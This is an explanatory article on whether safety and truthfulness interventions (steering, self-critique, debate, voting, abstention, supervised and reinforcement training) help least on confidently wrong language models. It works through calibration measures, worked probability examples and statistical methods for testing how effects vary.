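# Whether safety interventions work least on the most confidently wrong models

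## The claim and the terms it uses

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and some of what they write is false or harmful. Researchers have tried many ways to reduce this, such as asking a model to check its own answer, having several models argue, and adjusting the numbers inside a model while it runs. Each of these is an intervention, which is a change people make to a model or its output to make it more truthful or safer.

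Researchers usually judge an intervention by its average effect, meaning the average change over all the questions or models they tested. The worry is that interventions do the least where a model is both very confident and wrong, and that the average hides this.

A confident error is a single wrong answer given with high confidence. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) includes an example. When asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, a leading model answered "Geoffrey Hinton" and gave its confidence as 93%, but the winner was Michio Sugeno.

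Suppose an intervention removes half of a model's errors, and the model had said it was only about 50% sure of every answer that was corrected. The average improvement is large, but users already had a reason to check those answers. A user who reads "93% sure" has less reason to check and has gained nothing from the intervention. Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, quotes Danny Oppenheimer, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that users may be less sceptical than they should be when an AI asserts something with confidence. This is Oppenheimer's judgement, which his study did not measure, but it seems plausible. If the claim is true, an intervention can have a good average result and still give no protection against the errors people are most likely to believe.

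### Two readings of the claim

The claim could be about errors or about models. On the within-model reading, a given model's confident errors are harder to fix than its hesitant ones. On the across-model reading, the models that are most overconfident overall benefit least from an intervention. Either reading can be true without the other.

Take two invented models that each answer 100 questions and get 60 right, with 90% confidence in every right answer. The overconfident model makes 30 of its 40 errors at 90% confidence and 10 at 50%. The cautious model has the opposite mix, with 10 errors at 90% and 30 at 50%. Now ask both models to review their answers, and assume for simplicity that the review never spoils a right answer. Here are two ways it could go:

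| Which reading holds | Model | Confident errors fixed | Hesitant errors fixed | All errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-model only | Overconfident | 12 of 30 (40%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 20 of 40 |
| Within-model only | Cautious | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 10 of 40 |
| Across-model only | Overconfident | 3 of 30 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 40 |
| Across-model only | Cautious | 5 of 10 (50%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 20 of 40 |

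In the top two rows, each model's review is less likely to fix confident errors than other errors, yet the overconfident model gains twice as much as the cautious one, perhaps because it is better at reviewing its work. In the bottom two rows, the overconfident model gains far less, but how confident a model is in an error makes no difference to whether the review fixes it.

The readings are linked, though. If the review fixed 10% of confident errors and 50% of hesitant ones in both models, the overconfident model would lose 8 errors and the cautious model 16. The across-model reading would then be true only because the overconfident model has more confident errors, which the review fixes less often. So a difference between models does not by itself show that overconfident models are harder to correct for any other reason.

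Most published experiments compare errors within one model, and most concern facts or mathematics. Either reading is harder to apply to harmful behaviour, so a result about trivia questions may not carry over. When a model helps with a dangerous request, the request may have no right or wrong answer, and a high probability of complying is not the same as high confidence in a false statement.

### Measuring confidence

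Confidence is how sure a model is of an answer, and researchers measure it in three main ways. They can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. They can ask it the same question many times and see how often the answers agree, so nine matching answers out of ten would count as 90%. Or, if they have access to the model's token probabilities, they can use the ones it assigned to its answer.

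Asking a model to state its confidence as a number is the easiest method and works on any chatbot. But Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* that stated confidence usually falls between 80% and 100%, which makes it hard to distinguish a model's most confident errors from its other errors.

Stated confidence can also differ widely from performance. In the Carnegie Mellon study that Bittel describes, a version of Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 hand-drawn sketches. It identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified more than 14.

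A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. A perfectly calibrated model still makes confident errors. If it gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, ten should be wrong, and those errors don't make it overconfident.

The overconfidence gap is a model's average confidence minus its accuracy on the same questions, in percentage points. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 60 are right, the gap is 90 − 60 = 30 points. It made 40 confident errors where a calibrated model would have made ten. An overconfident model is one with a large gap across many questions. (In the invented example above, the overconfident model has a gap of 26 points and the cautious one a gap of 18, so even the cautious one is too sure of itself.)

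Many papers report a different number, expected calibration error or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin they take the difference between average confidence and accuracy, ignoring the sign, and then they average those differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

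Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number of answers. In the example of 100 answers at 90% confidence, all the answers fall in one bin, so the ECE is also 30 points (often written as 0.30).

The overconfidence gap and the ECE diverge when a model is overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others. If the model gives another 100 answers at 50% confidence and 80 of them are right, its average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the overconfidence gap is zero. The ECE is still 30 points because each bin is off by 30. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures because a high ECE shows that confidence and accuracy differ, but not which is higher. The claim is about overconfidence, so the gap is the better measure for it, and a study that reports only ECE leaves some uncertainty about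 whether a model is overconfident.

A model's measured calibration also depends heavily on how researchers read its confidence. Xu and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, on expert-level physics questions. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 47 points when the model stated its confidence as a number, 56 when the researchers estimated confidence from repeated samples, and about 26 when they used the probability of the first token. Accuracy stayed between 35% and 38% across the three methods. The same model could therefore look among the worst calibrated on one measure and fairly typical on another.

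Whether a model is overconfident also depends on the questions it is asked. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. But the models were overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, as people are. Chhikara found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had an ECE of 0.45 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions where it got 35% right, but 0.07 on the much easier TriviaQA, where it got 90% right. "Overconfident" therefore always means overconfident on some set of questions, and a comparison between models is fair only if they all answered the same ones.

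### The interventions

Steering changes a model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Researchers look for a direction in those numbers that goes along with some trait, for example by comparing the activations for true and false statements, and then add that direction to the activations while the model runs.

Self-critique means prompting a model again to check its answer for mistakes and revise it. The model gets no search results, test results or hint about whether the answer was wrong, so any correction has to come from the model itself.

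In debate, several models (or several copies of one) work on the same question and read each other's arguments, often for a few rounds. They might then vote on the answer, or a judge (a person or another model) might pick it.

Abstention is meant to make a model decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. A prompt or further training can encourage this, or a separate rule can withhold any answer whose confidence falls below a cut-off. A cut-off of 80% would not have withheld the Hinton answer. Abstention never corrects a wrong answer, and it can withhold right ones, so researchers have to count both the wrong and the right answers it withholds.

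### How much current models differ

The across-model reading applies only if models start out different, and they do. Some of the most recent evidence is about guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test, built by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in which models answer difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering without search tools. The instructions tell each model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than getting the answer wrong.

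Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate", though "guessing rate" is closer to what it measures. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. So the rate shows how often a model gave a wrong answer when it could have declined. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and its scores are not directly comparable with those from the original 6,000-question version.

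Rates varied widely among leading models in late 2026. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The October figures, from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and 11% and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, respectively.

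These are percentages of the questions a model failed to get right. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of all questions correctly, so 11% of the remaining 42% is about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Argon gave about 2 per 100. The published scores for Claude Opus 5.5 imply roughly 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per 100. Opus gets more right than either Google model but also gives several times as many wrong answers.

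The rate can change quickly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that on the earlier question set, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly.

However, the 59% should not be read as an overconfidence gap, because a model can guess instead of abstaining without stating high confidence, and the test doesn't collect confidence ratings. One model might guess on every question and, if asked, report 20% confidence each time, while another might decline whenever its confidence falls below 95%. The rate depends on how sure a model is, how sure it must be before it answers, and how closely it follows the instruction.

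There is separate evidence about stated confidence, some of it from older models. Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval, which gives a model a person's sex and current age and asks it to guess the age at which that person will die. The model also states the probability that its guess is within a certain number of years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability. Nearly all the models guessed about equally well, which makes the differences in confidence easy to see. Claude Haiku 3 scored 53.0% with an average confidence of 79.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.8% with an average confidence of 53.4%.

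Calibration also varies widely in newer leaderboard results. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard covers 2,500 very hard academic questions and lists a calibration error for most models, based on the confidence they state. The formula is related to ECE but penalises large mismatches more heavily. The errors range from 20 to 89. Two models near the top have accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4%, but one has a calibration error of 20 and the other 51. If the larger error comes from overconfidence, as is typical on this exam, then on the across-model reading, self-critique or steering would help that model less than the other.

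## Why confidence could weaken an intervention, or strengthen it

Suppose a model makes two errors, giving one wrong answer a probability of 95% and the other 60%. Each question has only two possible answers, so the right answers have probabilities of 5% and 40%. The calculations with these two errors are illustrations that simplify how real models behave.

Confidence here means the probability of the answer, so these predictions may not carry over to the confidence a model states.

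### Steering

The simplest theory of steering is that it moves the log-odds of an answer by a fixed amount. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of anything else, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

An answer at 50% has log-odds of zero. Log-odds stretch out the ends of the probability scale, so going from 95% to 99% is a bigger step than going from 50% to 80%. Here is what happens if steering subtracts 1.5 from the log-odds of each error:

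| | Confident error | Hesitant error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 95% | 60% |
| Log-odds before | 2.94 | 0.41 |
| Log-odds after | 1.44 | −1.09 |
| Probability after | 81% | 25% |
| Top answer after | Still wrong | Now right |

The two shifts are equal in log-odds. The hesitant error moved more than twice as far in percentage points (35 against 14). But the probability of the right answer almost quadrupled for the confident error, from 5% to 19%, and less than doubled for the hesitant one, from 40% to 75%. The choice of measure therefore determines which error steering appears to have helped more. If the model always gives its most probable answer, users would see only the hesitant error change.

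The strength of the intervention matters too. Subtracting 4 would flip both errors, and the confident one would fall further (69 percentage points against 57), because the hesitant one started at only 60%.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) derive the fixed shift in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They assume that a concept, such as a personality trait, corresponds to a direction in the activations, and that its log-odds rise in proportion to how far the activations lie along that direction. Steering along the direction with strength m then shifts the log-odds by a constant multiple of m, whatever the prompt. They tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using yes/no questions about whether it would say things that fit a persona, such as a psychopathic one. As the steering strength increased, the probability of matching answers followed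 the S-shaped curve the theory predicts. Their model of the combined effects of steering and examples in the prompt predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98.

However, the pattern broke down when the push was too large, and steering had no clear effect on another language model, phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their model to averages over many questions, so the result supports an equal push on average, but not necessarily on every question. The questions were about behaviour, so the result may not apply to factual errors.

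Other work suggests that the push varies a lot between questions. In the simplified model analysed in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), steering multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends on the token but not on its starting probability. Two questions with different answers could therefore get different pushes. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the push on 36 sets of two-choice questions, using an older Llama model. Steering moved the log-odds in the wrong direction for about a third of the questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between sets. If the push were larger for confident errors, the prediction in the table could reverse.

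Researchers can also make the push unequal on purpose. *RAPTOR* (2026) uses a rule to find the smallest push that brings each input to a target probability. To bring both errors down to 40%, the rule would subtract 3.35 from the confident one and 0.81 from the hesitant one, so the confident error would improve more. In practice, the rule relies on a small classifier that reads the model's activations, so reaching the target doesn't guarantee the answer changes.

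### Resampling and voting

Another way to fix an error is to ask again. If each sample independently gives the wrong answer with probability p, the chance that at least one of five samples is different is 1 − p⁵:

- Confident error: 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%
- Hesitant error: 1 − 0.60⁵ ≈ 92%

It would take about 50 samples to give the confident error the same 92% chance. With more than two possible answers, a different answer could also be wrong, so the chance of getting a right one would be lower.

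Some method then has to pick out the right answer from the samples, and a majority vote usually fails. In a vote of five, the right answer wins 0.1% of the time for the confident error and 32% of the time for the hesitant one. A single sample does better, and is right 5% and 40% of the time. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that as the number of samples grows, the vote almost surely returns the wrong answer whenever that answer is more probable than the right one.

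Voting can still help on average. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found that a vote of five raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 72% to 77% over seven benchmarks. According to the paper's theory, voting magnifies whichever answer is most probable, which helps when that answer is right but makes a confident error slightly more certain.

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took 16 samples per question from each of three open models on 150 competition mathematics questions. When the majority answer was wrong, the right answer appeared among the samples only 43% of the time, so even a perfect checker choosing from those samples would have failed to correct most of these errors.

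They then took eight more responses from the same model and changed the answer only if at least five agreed on a different one, which rarely happened. Having the model write programs and running them worked better. Under the same rule, this corrected 2.8 answers per 100 and made 0.7 correct answers wrong. Running a program might help because it brings in a result that doesn't come from the model's reasoning, although the study didn't isolate this as the cause.

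Running a model several times helps even less when its answers barely vary. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which used models to predict how individuals would vote, Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. Five runs were no more accurate than one for the worst-served group of voters.

Using different models may not avoid this problem, because they often share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, yet their majority vote scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of correlated votes. If the correlation between votes is γ, n voters are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent ones, so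 at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten.

The effect of self-critique is harder to predict. If the model reviews its answer by answering the question again from scratch, it has a 5% chance of fixing the confident error and a 40% chance of fixing the hesitant one. But the model can see its first answer, which might make it either more likely to find the error or more likely to repeat it.

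### Debate

The two main theories of debate give different predictions. In the model that Choi and colleagues use, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer and adds one each time it reads that answer from an agent in the debate. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total. If the agents start out alike, the expected belief stays the same from round to round (a martingale). The right answer would stay at 5% or 40% on average, so debate would help with neither error.

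This model also shows that the same evidence can change two equally confident errors by different amounts. An agent that is 95% confident in a wrong answer might have counts of 9.5 for that answer and 0.5 for the right one, or of 95 and 5. If each agent reads five more answers, two of them right, the first agent's confidence in the wrong answer falls to 83% and the second's only to 93%. So confidence alone may not predict how easily an error will change.

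In the other theory, from Hu and colleagues, debate can spread the truth if at least one agent starts with a response that strongly points to it, known as a "correct seed". By the five-sample calculation, at least one of five copies would start with a right answer 23% of the time for the confident error and 92% of the time for the hesitant one. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that the theories are compatible because debate is neutral when all agents are alike and helps when one has better information that the others can use.

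Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, measured how varied the starting answers are. Five copies of a small Qwen model gave only 1.45 distinct answers on average, and at least one copy was right 79% of the time. For a small Llama model, the figures were 1.92 and 74%. Choosing the most varied five from ten candidate answers raised the chance that at least one was right to about 90% for both models.

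More variety was associated with larger gains from debate, as the seed theory predicts, but the correlations were tiny (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama). They also include questions the models got right, so they are weak evidence about errors.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that, when confident answers are more likely to be right, debate improves beliefs on average if agents give those answers more weight. But on a question where the most confident agent is wrong, the agents give extra weight to its error.

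### Abstention

A rule that withholds answers below 80% confidence stops hesitant errors but misses those made at 95% confidence. Raising the cut-off to 96% would stop both, but it would also withhold more right answers. In a calibrated model, 95% of the answers given at 95% confidence are right, so the rule would withhold 19 right answers at that level for every wrong one. If an overconfident model is right on only 60% of those answers, the rule would withhold three right answers for every two wrong ones. Raising the cut-off could therefore be more useful for an overconfident model than for a calibrated one.

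The same blind spot affects any intervention that starts only when confidence is low. In the system that Yoa and colleagues built, one model answers first. If its token probabilities look confident, the system outputs the answer at once, and otherwise it consults other models one at a time. They prove that, under their assumptions, the gain in accuracy is at least

(share of uncertain questions) × (chance that a consulted model supplies a correct seed) × (improvement from seeing it)

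With invented values of 30%, 50% and 40 points, the gain is 6 points, all from questions on which the first model was unsure. The method assumes that accuracy does not rise with uncertainty. That can be true on average even if some confident answers are wrong.

### Training

Training changes the model, and the type of training makes a large difference. Let p be the probability of the wrong answer and z its log-odds. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

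Supervised training shows the model the right answer and minimises −ln(1 − p), the negative log of the right answer's probability. The gradient with respect to z is p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p, which is 0.95 for the confident error and 0.60 for the hesitant one. Training therefore pushes harder on the confident error.

Reinforcement learning instead lets the model answer and rewards it, say with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is 1 − p, and its gradient has size p(1 − p). That is about 0.05 for the confident error and 0.24 for the hesitant one, so the order reverses. The model has to produce the right answer before it can be rewarded for it, and on the confident error it does so only once in 20 attempts.

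Two papers derive the same relations more generally. *LongRLVR* (2026) finds the factor p(1 − p), multiplied by a difference in reward, when a model learns which parts of a long text to use. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that dividing the reinforcement-learning gradient by the chance of a right answer gives the gradient for maximising the log-probability of a right answer. In the example, this division gives the supervised gradients: 0.0475 / 0.05 = 0.95 and 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.60.

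Some methods fall in between. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, divides by √(p(1 − p)), as *Goldilocks RL* (2026) describes. This makes the gradient 0.22 for the confident error and 0.49 for the less confident one, which reduces the confident error's disadvantage but doesn't remove it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method whose gradient gets closer to the supervised one as the model makes more attempts per question. Its formula gives the confident error a gradient of roughly 0.53 with 16 attempts and 0.91 with 64, while the other error's gradient is about 0.60 in both cases.

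Supervised training's larger gradient on the confident error makes that error's log-odds start falling faster, but the error still takes longer to flip because it has further to go. If training follows each gradient in small steps until the wrong answer's probability falls to 50%, the confident error takes about 5 times as long as the hesitant one under supervised training, and about 15 times as long under reinforcement learning. (If the wrong answer starts with odds of o, the times are proportional to ln o + 1 − 1/o and 2 ln o + o − 1/o, respectively.) People who are told the right answer, by contrast, tend to correct confident errors more often than hesitant ones.

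*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compares reinforcement learning with supervised training. It proves that the reinforcement-learning gradient for an input becomes very small when nearly all of the model's outputs earn the same reward, even a poor one. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the spread of rewards before training had a correlation of 0.48 with how much reinforcement learning changed the average reward, but only 0.05 with how much supervised training changed it.

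Smaller experiments used the exact gradient, which ruled out unlucky sampling as the cause. Reinforcement learning still failed to correct these inputs in a reasonable time, while supervised training corrected them quickly. But the model in those experiments had spread its probability over several wrong labels. The result shows that a right answer with almost no probability is hard to reinforce, whether or not the model is confident in one particular wrong answer.

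Mei and Osband (2026) show in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* that when rewards are graded, training can reinforce a wrong answer the model already favours, because that answer earns more than the average if some alternatives are even worse. In a simulation that began with 94% probability on the worst of three options, standard training drifted towards a suboptimal choice and took more than 7,000 steps to escape. A modified gradient that gives less weight to rare, bad options escaped much faster. This can't happen when every wrong answer earns zero, because a wrong answer then never earns more than the average.

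### The predictions together

The fourth column compares how much effort it takes to fix each error.

| Intervention | Error at 95% | Error at 60% | Effort at 95% compared with 60% | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Falls to 81%, stays wrong | Falls to 25%, flips | 7 times the push to flip it | Equal push in log-odds |
| Five samples and a perfect checker | 23% chance of a fix | 92% chance of a fix | 10 times the samples for the same chance | Independent samples |
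| Majority vote of five | Right answer wins 0.1% of the time | Right answer wins 32% of the time | More votes make both worse | Independent samples |
| Debate between copies | Right answer stays at 5% on average | Right answer stays at 40% on average | No gain for either | Copies start alike and count all answers equally |
| Abstention below 80% | Rule lets it through | Rule withholds it | No amount of effort helps | Fixed threshold |
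| Supervised training | Gradient of 0.95 | Gradient of 0.60 | 5 times the training to flip it | Right answer available; questions don't affect each other |
| Reinforcement learning | Gradient of 0.05 | Gradient of 0.24 | 15 times the training to flip it | Reward only for right answers; questions don't affect each other |

These predictions concern errors within one model. They extend to comparisons between models only if the intervention acts equally strongly on each, which there is little reason to expect. For example, steering worked on Llama 3.1 8B but had no clear effect on phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that phi-4-mini may represent the concept differently or that the method may have found a poor direction, and neither explanation involves overconfidence.

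## How to test whether an effect depends on starting confidence

To check these predictions, researchers have to compare an intervention's effect where starting confidence was high with its effect where it was low. Most of the tools below, and most of the known mistakes, come from medicine, economics and sociology, where researchers have worked on such comparisons for decades. The mistakes can create a false appearance of the claimed pattern or hide a real one.

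### Average and conditional effects

Statisticians define an effect through potential outcomes. Every unit (a question, say, or a whole model) has two of them: Y(1), the outcome with the intervention, and Y(0), the outcome without it. The effect on that unit is Y(1) − Y(0). Athey and Wager (2019), in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests*, give the standard definitions of the average effect τ and the conditional effect τ(x):

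τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

E stands for the expected value, or average, and the vertical bar restricts it to units whose trait X has the value x. X is a moderator if τ(x) changes with x. The claim is that τ(x) shrinks towards zero as starting confidence rises. In the within-model reading, the units are one model's errors and x is the model's confidence in each. In the across-model reading, the units are models and x is each model's overconfidence gap.

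Researchers can test the same language model on the same question with and without steering, or before and after training if they keep a copy of the earlier model. In medicine, nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient, who either took the drug or didn't. If a model samples its answers, they can vary between runs, so researchers need repeated runs to estimate how often the model is right in each condition.

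The comparison is biased when the intervention is applied to only some questions and those questions aren't chosen at random. Some debate systems, for example, consult other models only when the first answer looks uncertain. Ihlo and Behr (2026), in *Splitting the Difference*, give an example in which the treatment has no effect on any of six units, but units that would have scored higher anyway are more likely to get it. The treated units therefore average 7/6 and the untreated ones 5/6, which looks like an effect of 1/3. Running every question with and without the intervention avoids this problem, and so does choosing at random which questions get it.

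### What an average can hide

Suppose 20 hypothetical models answer the same number of questions. An intervention works well on 14 of them and does nothing for the other six, which made the highest number of confident errors before the intervention.

| | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 models | 30% | 10% | −20 points |
| 6 models | 60% | 60% | 0 |
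| Mean of all 20 | 39% | 25% | −14 points |

The rate of confident errors falls by 14 points on average, a reduction of more than a third, but no single model's rate changes by 14 points. If each model answers 100 questions, the 20 models make 780 confident errors before the intervention, and 360 of them (46%) come from the six models it doesn't help. Afterwards those six still make 360 confident errors, but the total has fallen to 500, so their share rises to 72%.

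*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a related problem in training models on human ratings. When groups of users want different things, a model trained on their average preference may serve some groups badly.

To test the claim about confidence, researchers have to estimate how the effect changes with the starting point. Finding non-responders behind a falling mean is not enough. If the six models had also started at 30%, the mean would still have fallen from 30% to 16% without showing that those six hadn't responded. Their starting point couldn't have explained the lack of response, because it would have been the same as the other models'.

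### Regression with an interaction term

The simplest tool is a regression. Let T be 1 with the intervention and 0 without it, and let X be the starting confidence:

Y = a + bT + cX + dTX + error

The effect at confidence X is b + dX. Here d, the coefficient on the interaction term TX, is how much the effect changes for each extra point of confidence. If d is zero, the effect is the same at every confidence level. Suppose the units are a model's errors, Y is the chance of a right answer, and the fitted values are b = 50 points and d = −0.5. The intervention then adds 20 points at 60% confidence (50 − 30) but only 5 points at 90% (50 − 45).

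Testing whether an effect depends on starting confidence requires outcomes with and without the intervention, a measure of confidence taken before it, and enough errors at every level of confidence. Stated confidence is a poor measure because it rarely drops below 80%. The formula assumes that the effect changes linearly with confidence, so it can miss an effect that disappears only above 95%.

Estimating an interaction takes much more data than estimating an average effect. If half of the errors are confident and half are hesitant, the difference between the two groups' effects has twice the standard error of the average effect. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Estimating the difference as precisely as the average effect takes four times as many questions.

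*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends pairing results by question and averaging the differences, which removes the variation due to some questions being harder than others. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), pairing also makes the conclusion depend on the number of independent questions rather than the small number of models. This suits the within-model reading, where 5,000 questions are a large sample. But repeated answers to one question don't count as separate questions, and *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, reports that accounting for them can more than triple the standard error.

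### Multilevel models

Suppose researchers test ten models on 1,000 questions each. They have 10,000 answers but only ten overconfidence gaps, one per model. If they put all the answers into the regression above, with the gap as X, the regression would count each answer as an independent piece of evidence about overconfident models.

A multilevel model avoids this by giving each AI model its own effect. In the notation below, i is the question, j is the AI model and Zⱼ is that model's overconfidence gap:

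Yᵢⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼTᵢⱼ + errorᵢⱼ

bⱼ = g + hZⱼ + uⱼ

Here bⱼ is the intervention's effect on model j, and h shows how the effect changes as the gap widens. The across-model reading is a claim about h. The last term, uⱼ, covers everything else that makes a model respond more or less than its gap would predict, such as its size or its training. (The starting level aⱼ gets a similar equation.)

If we leave out uⱼ, we assume that the gap alone determines how a model responds. Heisig and Schaeffer (2019), in *Why You Should Always Include a Random Slope for the Lower-Level Variable*, measured the effect of this mistake in survey data from 28 countries. They tested 30 cases in which a trait of a country might change how two variables are related among its people. Adding the missing term reduced the t-ratio, the estimate divided by its standard error, by 42% on average. A reduction of that size lowers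 a t-ratio of 3.0 to 1.7, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Of 28 studies of this kind published in one sociology journal between 2011 and 2016, 17 left out every such term.

Some AI researchers already fit a separate slope for each model. *DEPART* (2026), a study of how performance varies between languages, does this for seven models, but seven is very few for learning about models in general.

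More questions can't make up for having few models. Suppose the true effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, and testing each model on 1,000 questions gives a standard error of 2 points for that model's effect. With ten models, the standard error of the average effect is √(10² + 2²) / √10, or about 3.2 points. Using 100,000 questions per model leaves it at about 3.2, while using 40 models cuts it to 1.6. The estimate of h has the same limitation.

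In *Multilevel Modelling of Country Effects*, Bryan and Jenkins studied this problem by simulating surveys with many people in each of a few countries. Their rough minimum is 25 countries for ordinary linear models and 30 for models of yes/no outcomes, such as whether an answer is right. They recommend more for estimating how much a country's trait changes an effect on individuals, which is the equivalent of h. With fewer countries, standard software tends to give standard errors that are too small, so researchers conclude too often that a country's trait matters.

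They also describe a two-step method that makes the limit easy to see. Adapted to AI, the method estimates the effect on each model separately, then plots those effects against the models' gaps. A study of eight models gives only eight points, however many questions each model answers.

Even small variation between models can matter when a study tests few of them. *AMEL* (2026) measured how earlier messages bias the judgements of 12 models on 63 items. Differences between items explained 6.6% of the variance, and differences between models explained only 2.6%. But the study had about five times as many items as models, so the models still added about twice as much uncertainty to the overall average (2.6/12 ≈ 0.22, against 6.6/63 ≈ 0.10).

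Some analyses deliberately leave this uncertainty out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats models as fixed because researchers usually pick particular ones and don't want to generalise to others. That makes sense for someone choosing which of four products to buy. But the across-model reading is about overconfident models in general, so a test of it has to treat the models studied as a sample of them.

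### Causal forests and sample splitting

Both methods require researchers to specify the moderator. *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (Wager and Athey, 2015) introduced the causal forest, which can search for moderators among many traits. The forest consists of many decision trees, each grown on a different random part of the data. Each tree splits the units by one trait after another (confidence above 85%, say, and then question length), using the splits that make the estimated effects on the two sides differ most. In each final group, the estimated effect is the average outcome with the intervention minus the average without it. The forest averages these estimates across trees.

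Searching through many possible groups can reveal patterns that nobody thought to specify, such as an intervention that fails only on confident errors about recent events. But it will also produce differences that are just noise. Suppose researchers compare the effect across 20 unrelated traits, none of which influences it, and each difference has a standard error of 3 points. The largest of the 20 differences will typically be more than 6 points.

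Sample splitting, which statisticians call honesty, protects against this by using one part of the data to choose the groups and another to estimate the effects within them. *Significance-First Splitting* (2026) describes the usual version as a 50/50 split. In the example, the trait with the spurious 6-point difference would show a difference of about zero, on average, in the half used for estimation.

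Splitting the data leaves less for each step. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, compared forests with and without splitting across 7,500 benchmark datasets and found that an honest forest can need up to 27% more data to be equally accurate. They argue against using honesty by default, but they were judging how well forests predict the effect on each individual. Exaggerated differences are the bigger problem when the aim is to test whether a difference exists at all, and Hou and Fernández-Loría found that honesty works reasonably well when differences are small or hard to detect. *Comparison of Methods that Combine Multiple Randomized Trials* (2023) left honesty out of its main simulations partly because it needs large samples.

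Splitting the data by question doesn't help if the real units are models. Athey and Wager show this with simulated data based on a US experiment of 10,391 students in 76 schools, which tested a short exercise that encouraged students to believe that intelligence can grow. When their causal forest ignored which school each student attended, its estimates of the effect had almost six times the variance, and the exercise seemed to work much better for some students than for others. When they sampled whole schools instead of individual students, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The first forest had fitted the quirks of particular schools, which wouldn't help predict results in a new school.

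A causal forest trained on 50,000 answers from ten AI models would have the same problem. If it sampled whole models, it would have only ten units, far too few to search for moderators. Forests are therefore more useful for the within-model version of the question, where one model can answer thousands of questions.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose 20 models all have a true confident-error rate of 40%, and an intervention does nothing. Researchers test each model on 100 questions. By luck alone, the measured rates will vary with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The five worst-scoring models will average about 46% and the five best about 34%. When the researchers test them again after the intervention, both groups will average about 40%. The worst five will appear to have improved by 6 points and the best five to have got worse by 6.

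In comparisons between models, regression to the mean makes the models that look worst at the start seem to benefit most. This hides any tendency for safety interventions to work least on the most confidently wrong models.

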